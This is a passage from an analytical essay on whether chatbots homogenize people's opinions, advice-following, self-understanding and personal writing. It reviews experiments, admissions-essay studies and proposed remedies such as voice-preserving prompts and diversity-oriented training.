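The survey answers give a rough idea of that share. If "good for society" is scored as 1, undecided as 0 and "not good" as −1, the average among people who wrote alone was close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.82. The favourable assistant's position was therefore about 1.2 standard deviations from the average opinion. A shift of 0.22 covers about 19 per cent of that distance, and the same calculation for the critical assistant gives about 15 per cent. These weights (0.19 and 0.15) are higher than those estimated from the students' ideas for uses of objects (0.11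 and 0.05) but lower than the 0.3 in the earlier example. If everyone used an assistant with the same slant and shifted towards it in this way, a weight of 0.17 would reduce the variance of opinions by about 31 per cent.

That is probably too high for ordinary use, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's argument, so the researchers had to maintain the slant by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, the assistant would often have helped people defend the opinions they already had.

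### Personal advice

Acting on advice about a job or a marriage can be much riskier than changing one's mind about fracking. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by Britain's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, a sample meant to represent the British population.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of them, participants discussed their health, career or relationships. These eight differed in whether the model's instructions emphasized safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included details from the participant's questionnaire. In the ninth, participants talked about their hobbies and interests.

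Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies. Many people will apparently try something a chatbot suggests even when they haven't brought it a problem, and it may have suggested some things they already intended to do. The trial relied on people's own reports and didn't compare the chatbot's advice with advice from a friend or a leaflet.

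People followed advice on serious matters as well as trivial ones. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had done what the chatbot suggested. People followed advice that would take more time or be harder to reverse about as often as easier advice.

Enock and Margetts found that British users trust chatbots much less on relationships than on health. In the trial, however, about 71 per cent of people who discussed relationships followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 73 per cent of those who discussed health, a difference that could be due to chance. People may act on advice from a source they say they don't much trust, perhaps because a particular suggestion seems sensible.

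Giving the model personal details from a questionnaire raised the share of participants who followed its advice only from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This small difference matters more for convergence than the high totals, because it means people are nearly as willing to follow advice from a model that has less information about them. But even without the questionnaire, the model had 20 minutes to gather details of a participant's situation, so its advice wasn't the same for everyone.

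The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the advice. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's well-being compared with discussing hobbies, and the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. In Doshi and Hauser's story-writing experiment, AI helped individual writers but made their stories less varied as a group. If advice works as it did in the advice trial, people could come to handle problems in more similar ways without gaining much individually.

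But people can follow a chatbot's advice without adopting its explanation. A chatbot might suggest that the woman with two small children tell her partner when she needs an evening alone. She could do this and find that it works while still believing that the reason is her night shifts. The trial measured what people did and how they felt, so it is good evidence that people act on a chatbot's suggestions but only weak evidence that they adopt its view of them.

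### Choices that an AI makes for someone

Some people let an AI choose for them, and then its preferences can affect the outcome without persuading anyone. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied how this affects people's tastes. Their first study used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. They repeatedly had GPT-4o choose between two pages that the same user followed, such as a singer's and a newspaper's. Without information about the user, its picks were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than random ones. When it was given a description of the user and a list of ten other pages they followed, the difference fell to 0.08.

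In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. AI agents (models that act on someone's behalf) then chose the same number from the same lists. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the people's, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agent that knew nothing about the person | Agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history |
|---|---|---|
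| How unusual the choices were | 2.20 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Spread across categories, such as comedy and drama | 0.29 higher | No clear difference |
| How much one person's choices differed in content | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz says that models predict the most likely word or event, which is "by definition" average. That describes the first agent well. The second agent's picks were less popular than people's, but more similar to one another.

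"Unusual" here means unpopular, and unpopular choices aren't necessarily different from one another. If the personalized agents had recommended the same obscure documentary to a hundred people, every one of those recommendations would have scored as unusual. The agents were also generally no more likely to make eccentric choices for people with eccentric taste, unless they had seen what those people chose from the same kind of list.

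Nobody had to accept what the agents chose, so these results are more about models than people. The second study also tested a gentler influence by having ChatGPT sort the lists for some participants, either in general or for that person in particular, while others saw them in random order. With all 150 items still available, the sorting made almost no difference to what people chose, though personalized sorting had a small effect on how unusual their choices were.

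A chatbot rarely lists as many as 150 explanations for someone's behaviour. It may also narrow its explanations over time, as the personalized agents narrowed their choices. For example, if it remembers that the widow lost her husband, it might explain her break-ups, her bad sleep and her quarrel with her sister as grief. She would then have fewer ways of understanding herself than before, but a measure of convergence would not detect this, because her account would still be quite different from those of the other two people in the example.

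### One personality sketch for a whole class

In the best-known experiment on whether people accept an account of themselves, done in the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same personality sketch, presented as each student's individual result. He had put it together largely from an astrology book, and it included the line "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." When the students rated how well the sketch described them, from 0 to 5, the average was 4.26.

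Forer's result shows that links 2 and 3 of the hypothesis can both hold without anyone noticing. Thirty-nine people can receive the same description of themselves, and nearly all of them can sincerely feel that it fits. So a user's statement that ChatGPT understood them perfectly is little evidence that its answer was specific to them. The students discovered the trick because they were in the same room, but chatbot users would have to compare their answers to notice any similarity, as some people did when they posted their portraits on Reddit.

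Psychologists who repeated the experiment found that people accept such sketches more readily when the content is flattering and when they think it is specifically about them. Chatbots often provide both, since they tend to praise their users and respond to what a user has just typed. In a 2024 experiment, Eunhae Lee and colleagues gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. This suggests that acceptance depends partly on the reader, however good the prediction is.

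But rating a sketch as accurate is a weak form of taking it over. In Forer's sketch, students also read that they had abilities they weren't using. One might have thought of the piano and another of mathematics, and both could have agreed without changing how they saw themselves. Many people can accept a vague account because they fill in the details themselves. "You avoid closeness because of your childhood" leaves much less to fill in. Fewer people would accept it, but those who did would come to share the same explanation of their behavior.

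### When an AI rewrites someone's own account

*Rewriting the Self*, whose participants described feeling both helped and misrepresented, also measured their reactions. The study took place in the summer of 2024 with 28 people, 27 of them graduate students. None of the participants reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then looked for unhelpful patterns of thinking in the text, challenged them and rewrote the text more constructively, still in the first person. Participants rated their emotions and the text before and after reading the new version.

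| Measure | Scale | Average change | Share of people who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1–5 | −0.61 | 61% |
| Intensity of emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 | 75% |
| The text fits who I want to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 54% |
| The text fits who I am now | 1–5 | −1.29 | 68% |
| The text feels like mine | 1–5 | −1.93 | 79% |

The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall in negative emotion may have come from writing about the problem or from a few minutes passing. The fall in ownership is hardly surprising, because participants were comparing a text they had just written with one GPT-4o had written. The fall in how well the text fitted them is more informative, because most people recognized themselves less in the result even though the researchers had told the model to keep each writer's style.

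Some participants did adopt part of the new account. *Rewriting the Self* describes a woman who was writing about a past relationship. The AI's version used the word "beneficial", and she said she had never thought about the relationship that way. Another participant felt he had failed to help a neighbour. After reading that he and his community could work together for a safer environment, he began to see his neighbours as allies and felt less alone. Both came away with a new interpretation of their own experience, which is much closer to the hypothesis than a shift in opinion about standardized tests.

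Others resisted, often over a single word. One participant changed the words "I commit" in a sentence about embracing their identity because the phrase sounded too certain. Another, whose visa kept him from visiting his family, dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". A woman who wanted to convey how worried she had been until the last moment complained that the AI had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". If people simply gave the AI authority over their stories, as in narrative deference, they would have accepted these sentences.

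The first-person voice made some people more receptive and others less. One participant said the suggestions felt as if they were "really coming from me". Another asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several said they would accept a new perspective more easily from a separate voice that addressed them as "you". Chatbots normally speak to users that way, so the study may overstate how much people would resist in an ordinary conversation. The researchers also asked participants to mark what they disliked in the text, which few people do at home, and this may have added to the resistance.

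GPT-4o followed the same steps for all 28 participants, whether they wrote about a neighbour, a visa or a past relationship. It found distorted thoughts, replaced them with balanced ones and connected the result with the person's values. One participant's version described a habit of questioning everything as "an area for growth rather than a fixed flaw", which could be said of almost any habit. Participants who learned the method could apply it to the next problem alone, as with the strategies in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, and their later accounts might become more alike. But the researchers measured how each person felt about their text, not how similar the 28 texts were or how people wrote about themselves later.

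### How long people keep what they take over

The evidence is strongest that people take over a chatbot's opinions and advice. Large randomized experiments found that people's opinions shifted on several issues, and most people said they had acted on the advice they received. The evidence that people take over a chatbot's accounts of them consists of a classroom demonstration, a study of 28 people, and the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people's ratings of their own traits moved slightly towards GPT-4o's.

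Follow-ups were shortest in the studies where long ones would have been most useful for testing the hypothesis. Luettgau and colleagues returned to their participants after two or three weeks, but asked about advice. The career trial analysed by Nepal and colleagues followed up after a month, but measured outcomes such as commitment to career plans. The opinion experiments and the reframing study ended with a survey in the same session. Nobody asked the woman who had found the word "beneficial" whether she still thought of the relationship that way a month later, so we don't know if she soon forgot the word or kept telling the story that way.

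## Personal writing before and after ChatGPT

Every year, American teenagers applying to university write about a page on who they are and what made them that way, and the universities keep these essays. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so researchers can compare essays written before and after that date. These comparisons cover far more people than experiments do, and researchers don't have to recruit the writers or ask them about AI.

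### More varied words, less varied ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues made the largest such comparison, using personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four American universities. They measured how varied the words in each essay were, how varied the ideas in its sentences were, and how much the whole essay differed from other applicants' essays. After ChatGPT's release, the words became more varied, but the ideas within each essay became less varied and the essays became more alike.

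In an invented example, an applicant writes about repairing bicycles with her uncle. Her own draft repeats "fix" and "bike" but moves from a bent wheel to her uncle's divorce to why she distrusts instruction manuals. A draft written with AI might vary the words, using "restore", "mend" and "revive", but make the same point in every sentence, that patience pays off. If another applicant's essay about a school play also made that point, the two essays would also be more alike.

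Only the comparison between whole essays measures whether different people's writing has become more alike, which is what this hypothesis is about. An essay that keeps making one point is narrow, but it may still be unlike anyone else's. With this many essays, statistical tests can also detect changes too small for a reader to notice, so a significant result shows the direction of the change but not whether it is large enough to matter.

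The first version of the study, *Impersonal Statements*, covered 83,160 applicants, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. They found the same pattern after adding more applicants and universities. The change was widespread but strongest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. Winthrop, in *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.'s Effects on Creativity*, also includes neurodivergent students among those most affected. People whose writing differs most from a model's have the furthest to move towards it, as the Indian writers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues seemed to do.

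In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, an earlier study of 2,200 admissions essays, Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each additional essay by a person added more new ideas to the collection than each additional essay by GPT-4.

### Experiments with the same kind of essay

Comparing different years can't by itself show that AI caused the change, so Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, which included some of the applicants from the main study. Students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022, then used AI either to revise them or to write new ones, according to an opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Both the revised and the new essays had more varied words but less varied ideas, and were less distinct from other essays. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones, so an applicant who asks AI for corrections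 probably loses less distinctiveness than one who asks it for an essay.

The experiments also suggest why words and ideas moved in opposite directions. When people write unaided, essays with more varied words tend to have more varied ideas. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in text by language models. Readers used to human writing may therefore mistake a wide vocabulary for original thinking. Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, and the variety of the words explained why. They did so even when considering many essays together, which should have made the repeated ideas easier to notice.

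Some experienced readers have noticed application essays becoming more alike since ChatGPT's release. Will Geiger, who estimates that he had read about 10,000 of them before then, told The Hechinger Report that soon afterward he began to see the same examples and words in essays by different students, along with more very tidy five-paragraph essays.

### How much of the text comes from a model

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each included five essays, and the programme prohibited AI use. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those that it classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, so it seems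 to produce few false positives. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay by 56 per cent of applicants. The share was 69.3 per cent among international applicants and 38.6 per cent among domestic ones.

The 56 per cent is the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay, not the share of essays. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, such applicants had 2.32 flagged essays on average. If that was also true in 2025, about 26 per cent of all essays were mainly AI-written (0.56 × 2.32 / 5). Many more may have contained some AI text, since the count left out essays that the detector classified as mixed.

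Undergraduate applicants may have used AI less, at least at first. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 per cent of college applicants had used AI for their personal essays, and a fifth of those had used it to produce a final draft. They also cite an estimate that in the year after ChatGPT's release, 8 to 10 per cent of the text in essays sent to one engineering school resembled a model's writing.

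Even these shares could make a collection of essays more alike without any change in what people write by themselves. Suppose that two essays by people have an average similarity of 0.20, two essays by AI have 0.40, and one of each has 0.25. If AI wrote a quarter of the essays, the average over all pairs would be

0.0625 × 0.40 + 0.375 × 0.25 + 0.5625 × 0.20 = 0.231

This is 16 per cent higher than 0.20, although the people who wrote their own essays are as varied as before. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays, the average would be 0.211. To learn whether people's own writing had changed, researchers could compare only the essays that a detector classifies as human, before and after the release. Any AI essays that the detector missed could still skew the comparison.

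### A court ruling in the same cycle

The first full admissions cycle with ChatGPT was also the first after the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling, which stopped American universities from considering an applicant's race as such. Applicants could still discuss race in their essays (Fortune, 2023), and some universities changed their essay questions that year. A new question about identity could make essays more alike even if applicants didn't use AI. Applicants from racial minorities had the most reason to write about race, and they are among those whose essays changed most.

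A later version of *Impersonal Statements*, by Moon's team, reports that neither trends from before ChatGPT's release nor the effects of the pandemic explained the results. But checking for earlier trends can't separate the effects of two changes that happened in the same cycle.

There are still two good reasons to think AI was at least partly responsible. The experiments produced the same combination of changes, and the ruling doesn't obviously explain why words became more varied while ideas became less so. Comparing universities that changed their questions with those that kept them would help determine how much the ruling contributed.

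In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) examined 81,663 applications to one selective university. They found that after 2023 the essays became more similar in surface features of language, such as variety of vocabulary and word length. The largest changes were among applicants whom the university rejected and those whose application fee it had waived because of financial need. They name the ruling and the recovery from the pandemic as possible confounders.

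This can be compatible with the finding that words became more varied. If applicants with a plain vocabulary begin to use a wider one, average word diversity rises while the gap between them and other applicants shrinks. Estimated AI use also rose more among poorer applicants, who are less likely to be able to pay for an essay coach and may have used a chatbot instead.

Telling a chatbot more about oneself may not restore the variety. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants with essays that models wrote in response to the same kind of question. Giving the models an applicant's identity did not make their essays less alike. A category such as "first-generation student" gives a model very little information about a person's life.

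### Stories, local news and scientific abstracts

Admissions essays could be a special case because applicants have so much at stake. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 880,000 texts of several kinds. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Most of the texts came from three collections that span ChatGPT's release. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in writing complexity.

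| Texts | Number | Variety before ChatGPT | Immediately after its release | In the following months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell |
| Local news on Patch | 379,583 | Rose slightly | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | Already falling | No clear change | Fell faster |

All three collections became less varied after ChatGPT's release, but scientific abstracts were converging before anyone could have used it to write them. Variety in Patch's local news fell sharply when reporters had only just discovered ChatGPT, which is too early for the tool to explain the drop, so something else may have changed at Patch.

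Sourati and colleagues also tested whether variety fell after months with more AI-written text. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but they found no clear link for the news. The Reddit result is rather fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each month, and with only 83 months of data, that leaves little information for each estimate.

A separate test gives better evidence of cause. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models reword them or correct their grammar. In most cases, the variance in complexity fell, and the significant reductions were between 21 and 50 per cent. The variance rose in at least one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

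The rewritten texts kept nearly the same meaning as the originals by the researchers' measure, so only their style converged. Moon's applicants show a different pattern, probably because some let a model choose what to write about. A model asked to rephrase a finished story has little opportunity to change the subject, but it may still change the explanation inside the story, as van Nuenen's rewrites of personal stories suggest.

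### Losing track of the writer

Sourati and colleagues then tested how much a rewritten text still reveals about its writer. They used essays, speeches and other texts by people whose traits they knew from other records, such as questionnaires. They trained computer programs to guess those traits from the original texts, then gave the programs the rewritten versions. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better guesses.

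| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

The average drop was only about six points, but the original scores were not far above chance. Rewriting removed about 85 per cent of the programs' advantage over chance for age, and between 36 and 52 per cent for the other traits. When they were wrong, the programs more often took the writers for older people, men and Democrats, and underestimated their empathy.

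Some of the loss may come from the method, because the programs had been trained on unedited writing. They might have done better if the researchers had trained them on rewritten texts, where different words could indicate a person's age. After rewriting, swearing was still linked to certain personality traits, but long words were no longer linked to openness to experience.

Gemini's edits to essays written years ago did not make the writers older or less empathic. Models have probably edited many of the admissions essays too, so changes in those essays may not reflect changes in the people who wrote them.

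### News, speech and words that sound like AI

If people pick up a model's habits, the words typical of it should also become more common in language it did not produce. Written news is not a very good test of this, because a model may have written some of it. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (roughly, "Why is everything written with AI so alike?"), reports a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages. The 20 words most typical of AI became more common in 26 of the languages, and the average increase was 15.1 per cent.

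An increase of 15 per cent is small for a single word. Use of "trauma" would have grown by about that much in three years if its old trend had continued. It is harder to explain why words typical of AI writing rose in so many languages at once, though the languages aren't independent, because news agencies translate one another's stories. The simplest explanation is that journalists used AI to write or translate some of the articles.

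Speech is a better test, because most people don't ask a chatbot what to say next. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic YouTube talks and podcasts used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. A lecturer may be reading from notes that ChatGPT helped to write, but this is less likely in a conversational podcast. People seem to pick up some of the vocabulary, but adopting a new account of their childhood would be a much bigger change.

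People can also drop a word once it becomes embarrassing. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after critics pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less notice, kept becoming more common. Writers may have stopped using AI, or they may have edited out words that suggested they had used it.

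Applicants have a practical reason to do the same. Isley and colleagues found that in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After the researchers adjusted for several hundred details from the application files, the gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. When they also adjusted for essay quality, which AI had improved, the gap rose to about 6 points. Applicants may also have differed in relevant ways that the researchers could not measure.

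The programme didn't use a detector to screen essays, so any penalty for using AI must have come from the readers. In a separate test, admissions officers could tell AI essays from human ones moderately well. GPTZero classified 67.8 per cent of the essays they thought were probably AI-written as AI-written. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written the essay.

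This seems to conflict with the finding that raters judged essays from after ChatGPT's release more creative. But a reader can enjoy an essay's vocabulary until they suspect it came from AI. An applicant's best strategy may be to accept the help and hide the signs of it, but the signs people know how to hide are mostly words and punctuation. Removing "delve" from the bicycle essay while keeping its lesson about patience would make it sound more human, but no more distinct from the others. A penalty for sounding like AI could therefore restore variety in wording without restoring much variety in ideas.

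### Whether the applicants believe their essays

Long before chatbots, college applicants shaped their personal statements to please the people who would help decide whether to admit them. An essay coach with 20 years' experience wrote in Fortune (2023) that anxiety about getting in had already made candid essays rare, and that admissions officials had long found essays a poor guide to what students were like when they arrived. A girl who gave up swimming because she couldn't stand the coach may write that an injury taught her resilience, but she still knows why she gave it up.

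An applicant's essay could become more like everyone else's without any change in how she understands herself. Conversely, applicants who want to stand out might choose very different subjects, such as beekeeping or a brother's arrest, while privately explaining themselves in much the same way.

Adam Green, who leads the laboratory behind the study of 372,793 applicants, says in an interview for Design Observer's *Suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar* (2026) that students who use AI to write about their lives look at the result and think "this is me". He concludes that their understanding of their own life story is becoming homogenized along with their essays. If he is right, this would be the most direct evidence yet for the hypothesis, but he gives no figures in the interview for how many students felt this way or how strongly.

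Forer's students also recognized themselves in a generic personality sketch, and an admissions essay at least contains the right names and events. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that people who used AI heavily in a writing experiment were more likely to say the text was not in their voice. Both observations could be true, since a student might reject an essay's tone but accept its account of what happened.

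The essay could plausibly change the student, though. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may infer their opinions from what they have written, and applicants often spend weeks on a personal statement, show it to their parents and discuss it in interviews. By the spring, the girl who gave up swimming might half believe in the injury. But a student who told the same story with a coach's help might come to believe it too, so any test would need to compare students who used AI with students who had a coach.

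Universities could run such a study fairly cheaply by asking new students, a few months after they arrive, to describe the events in their application essays again, by hand and with nothing at stake. If the explanations of students who had used AI resembled one another more than other students' explanations did, and more than their own earlier unaided writing did, that would be much stronger evidence than the essays. The main difficulty would be getting students to admit that they had used AI on an application that prohibited it.

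## Whether convergence would be harmful, and what has been tried against it

Even if students who used AI explained themselves in more similar ways, this wouldn't by itself show that anything had gone wrong. Medical students explain a fever more similarly at the end of their training than at the start, which is partly why people trust doctors. Whether convergence in self-understanding is harmful depends a great deal on how good the shared explanation is and what it replaces.

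### One mistake repeated across many people

In the mid-twentieth century, many American psychiatrists believed that cold, distant mothers caused their children's autism. Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a school for disturbed children in Chicago, popularized the idea in *The Empty Fortress* (1967). Mothers who believed it searched their own behaviour for what they had done to their child. The psychologist Bernard Rimland, who had an autistic son, had already argued for a biological cause in 1964, but families kept hearing the older explanation for years.

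One chatbot that is wrong in 30 per cent of cases misleads as many people, on average, as a thousand advisers who are each wrong that often. But the advisers' mistakes differ, so a person who compares their advice with a neighbour's may notice a mistake. A chatbot is likely to make the same mistake about similar people. If it told every night worker who neglects a partner that they fear closeness, when the real cause was their shifts, workers who compared its answers would become more confident in that explanation, and none of them would see much reason to complain about the shifts.

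A single source is easier to correct, though. A developer who discovered the mistake could fix it for every user in one update, while Rimland had to persuade psychiatrists and parents more or less one at a time.

### Thinking too much

In Shona, the most widely spoken language in Zimbabwe, people often describe distress as *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". The psychiatrist Vikram Patel and colleagues studied the term in Harare in the 1990s. It describes both the distress and its cause, with the person becoming ill from constantly thinking about a problem, such as a bad marriage or having no money for the children. "Depression" refers to a condition without specifying its cause. A neighbour may suggest a doctor if she hears that someone is depressed, but may ask what the problem is if she hears that the person is thinking too much.

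The Zimbabwean psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda built a treatment, the Friendship Bench, around this way of talking. Lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, sit with patients on a wooden bench outside a clinic and help them choose a problem to work on. They call the first stage *kuvhura pfungwa*, "opening the mind". Chibanda and colleagues tested it in 2016 with 573 patients at 24 clinics in Harare. Six months later, patients who used the bench averaged 3.81 on a 14-point scale of symptoms, compared with 8.90 for those who received slightly improved usual care.

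The trial didn't compare local words with imported ones, so it can't show that the words made the difference. Its method, problem-solving therapy, came from abroad, which suggests that people can benefit from foreign treatments while keeping their own vocabulary. In a 2015 review of 138 publications, Bonnie Kaiser and colleagues found expressions for thinking too much, like *kufungisisa*, in many parts of the world. These overlapped with depression, anxiety and trauma but didn't match any of them exactly.

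A local term also gives people a shared template for explaining themselves, which makes them more alike. If chatbots taught Shona speakers to say "depression" instead of a local term, their accounts might still differ from one another as much as before. The lost variety would appear only in a comparison between Zimbabwe and other countries, so researchers who measured similarity only within Harare would miss it.

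The USC Dornsife news article *AI is changing more than your writing* reports on an opinion piece about this kind of cultural loss. The piece's lead author, Yalda Daryani, argues that ways of thinking can't be recovered once they disappear. That may be too strong for written ideas, which later generations can revive, but a word used mostly in conversation is easier to lose. Nobody appears to have tested whether Shona speakers who use chatbots say *kufungisisa* less often.

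### Whether varied groups solve problems better

Sourati and colleagues argue that a loss of variety would harm everyone, because groups with varied ways of thinking are better at solving problems. They cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who simulated teams searching for the highest number on a ring of random numbers. Each team member could check only the numbers at a few fixed distances ahead. The best individual searchers tended to use similar distances, so a team of them got stuck in the same places. A team picked at random scored about two points higher on a 100-point scale.

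The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the benefit in the simulation came from randomness rather than diversity. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that teams of the best searchers won when the numbers on the ring were less random, so that high numbers tended to be near each other. Real problems are often like this, because experience with one case usually helps with the next.

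These simulations are also very different from explaining a break-up, where people are usually trying to understand only their own relationship. The argument applies best where many people have the same problem and somebody has to work out why.

### What shared explanations are good for

A woman may notice that her husband is strict about money, gets upset when she is late and doesn't like her sister, and she can find an innocent explanation for each. The American sociologist Evan Stark used the term "coercive control" for a pattern in which one partner dominates the other by restricting money, movement and contact with other people. If she knows the term, she may see all three as parts of one pattern. Parliament made such behaviour a crime in England and Wales in 2015, so the term can also help her explain to the police what is happening.

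If a hundred women replaced a hundred different excuses for their husbands with the term "coercive control", their accounts would become much more similar. This would be a clear improvement for the women whose situations the term described correctly, much as the term "sexual harassment" was for the women in Fricker's example. Measuring similarity can't show whether people have improved their understanding in this way or have all adopted the same mistake.

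Shared words are also useful because other people know them. A Zimbabwean nurse in Leeds who tells her doctor that she "thinks too much" may be told to relax. If she says "depression", she is more likely to get treatment and perhaps a support group. She would be best off with both expressions, using "depression" with her doctor and "thinking too much" with her mother. So whether a chatbot uses psychiatric language matters less than whether it adds to her own words or replaces them.

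### How a group can lose when each member gains

Suppose ten nurses on one ward have each become distant from their partners because of a new rota. A nurse thinking alone has a 40 per cent chance of working this out. A chatbot has a 60 per cent chance, but it would give all ten nurses the same explanation, right or wrong.

| Who asks the chatbot | Chance that a nurse who asks is right | Chance that all ten miss the cause |
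|---|---|---|
| Nobody | n/a | 0.6% |
| Eight of the ten | 60% | 14% |
| All ten | 60% | 40% |

The figures in the last column are 0.6¹⁰, 0.4 × 0.6² and 0.4. Each nurse improves her own chances by asking the chatbot. But the ward as a whole is far more likely to find the answer if no one asks it, provided that one nurse who identifies the rota can convince the others. Doshi and Hauser found the same kind of social dilemma among story writers.

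The example is exaggerated, because real nurses talk to one another and their guesses were never independent. It also assumes that the others recognize the right answer when they hear it. But it shows that a few people who think separately can preserve much of what a group would otherwise lose. It also suggests that the loss would matter most when people's problems have a shared cause that they could do something about together, as with the ten nurses. The widow's grief is her own, so nobody else is worse off if a chatbot helps her understand it through a common explanation.

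A chatbot that is right more often overall may still leave some people worse off, because it may be wrong more often about those whose lives rarely appear in its training text. Applicants from racial and linguistic minorities, whose essays changed most after ChatGPT's release, may be among them.

### Asking the model for something else

Each user has good reason to take the chatbot's help, so the easiest remedies to adopt are those that keep the help and change how people ask for it. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen tested one such remedy, an instruction to improve a story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The table gives the average size of the change across his 13 markers of style, in standard deviations.

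| Model | "Improve" | "Improve" while preserving voice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |
| Average | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% |

The instruction to preserve the voice made the changes smaller, but 85 per cent of the markers still moved in the same direction as without it. Choosing a different model could make more difference, because GPT-5.4 changed the stories less under the plain instruction than the other two models did when told to preserve the voice.

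The instruction seemed to limit what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55 per cent, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 per cent. Van Nuenen also looked at how narrators described events, and found that with the instruction the models almost completely stopped cutting clauses about doing or perceiving something. But they still added phrases such as "looking back" and removed words such as "because". The widow's story might therefore keep her partner's shoes by the door but lose the sentence saying that they were the reason she left.

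A user can also ask for several answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to list several possible responses and estimate the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one directly. Someone who asked a chatbot for several possible reasons they pull away from partners might see grief and tiredness listed alongside fear of closeness. The probabilities would only be the model's estimates, though, and people who tend to accept the first answer are probably less likely to ask for others.

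### Training models to vary their answers

Developers could train models to give more varied answers, so that users wouldn't have to ask for variety. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta changed the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to tune a model. They collected many answers to each question, then trained the model to prefer a rare, good answer over a common, poor one. Compared with standard training, the model invented people whose attributes were 45.6 per cent more varied and wrote stories that were 74.6 per cent more varied, with about the same quality.

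Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues tried a related method in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025). In training, they gave more weight to good answers that differed from other answers to the same prompt. Their best model, which was quite small, wrote pieces about as varied as a human-written collection, with a slight loss of quality.

These are large gains with small drawbacks, but under the population model they might add little variety to how people explain themselves. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.3, where the chatbot's accounts varied slightly and were unrelated to the user, users' variance afterwards was 0.508. Raising the variance of the accounts by 74.6 per cent would increase this only to 0.521. If the accounts were also tailored to users' own views, with a correlation of 0.8, the same change would increase users' variance from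 0.658 to 0.720. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat the measure of story diversity as a variance.

Variety for its own sake could also do harm. A story can be good in many forms, but an explanation of the widow's break-ups has to fit her history. Blaming them on night shifts would make a chatbot's answers more varied without helping her. She needs an answer that depends more on the facts of her life.

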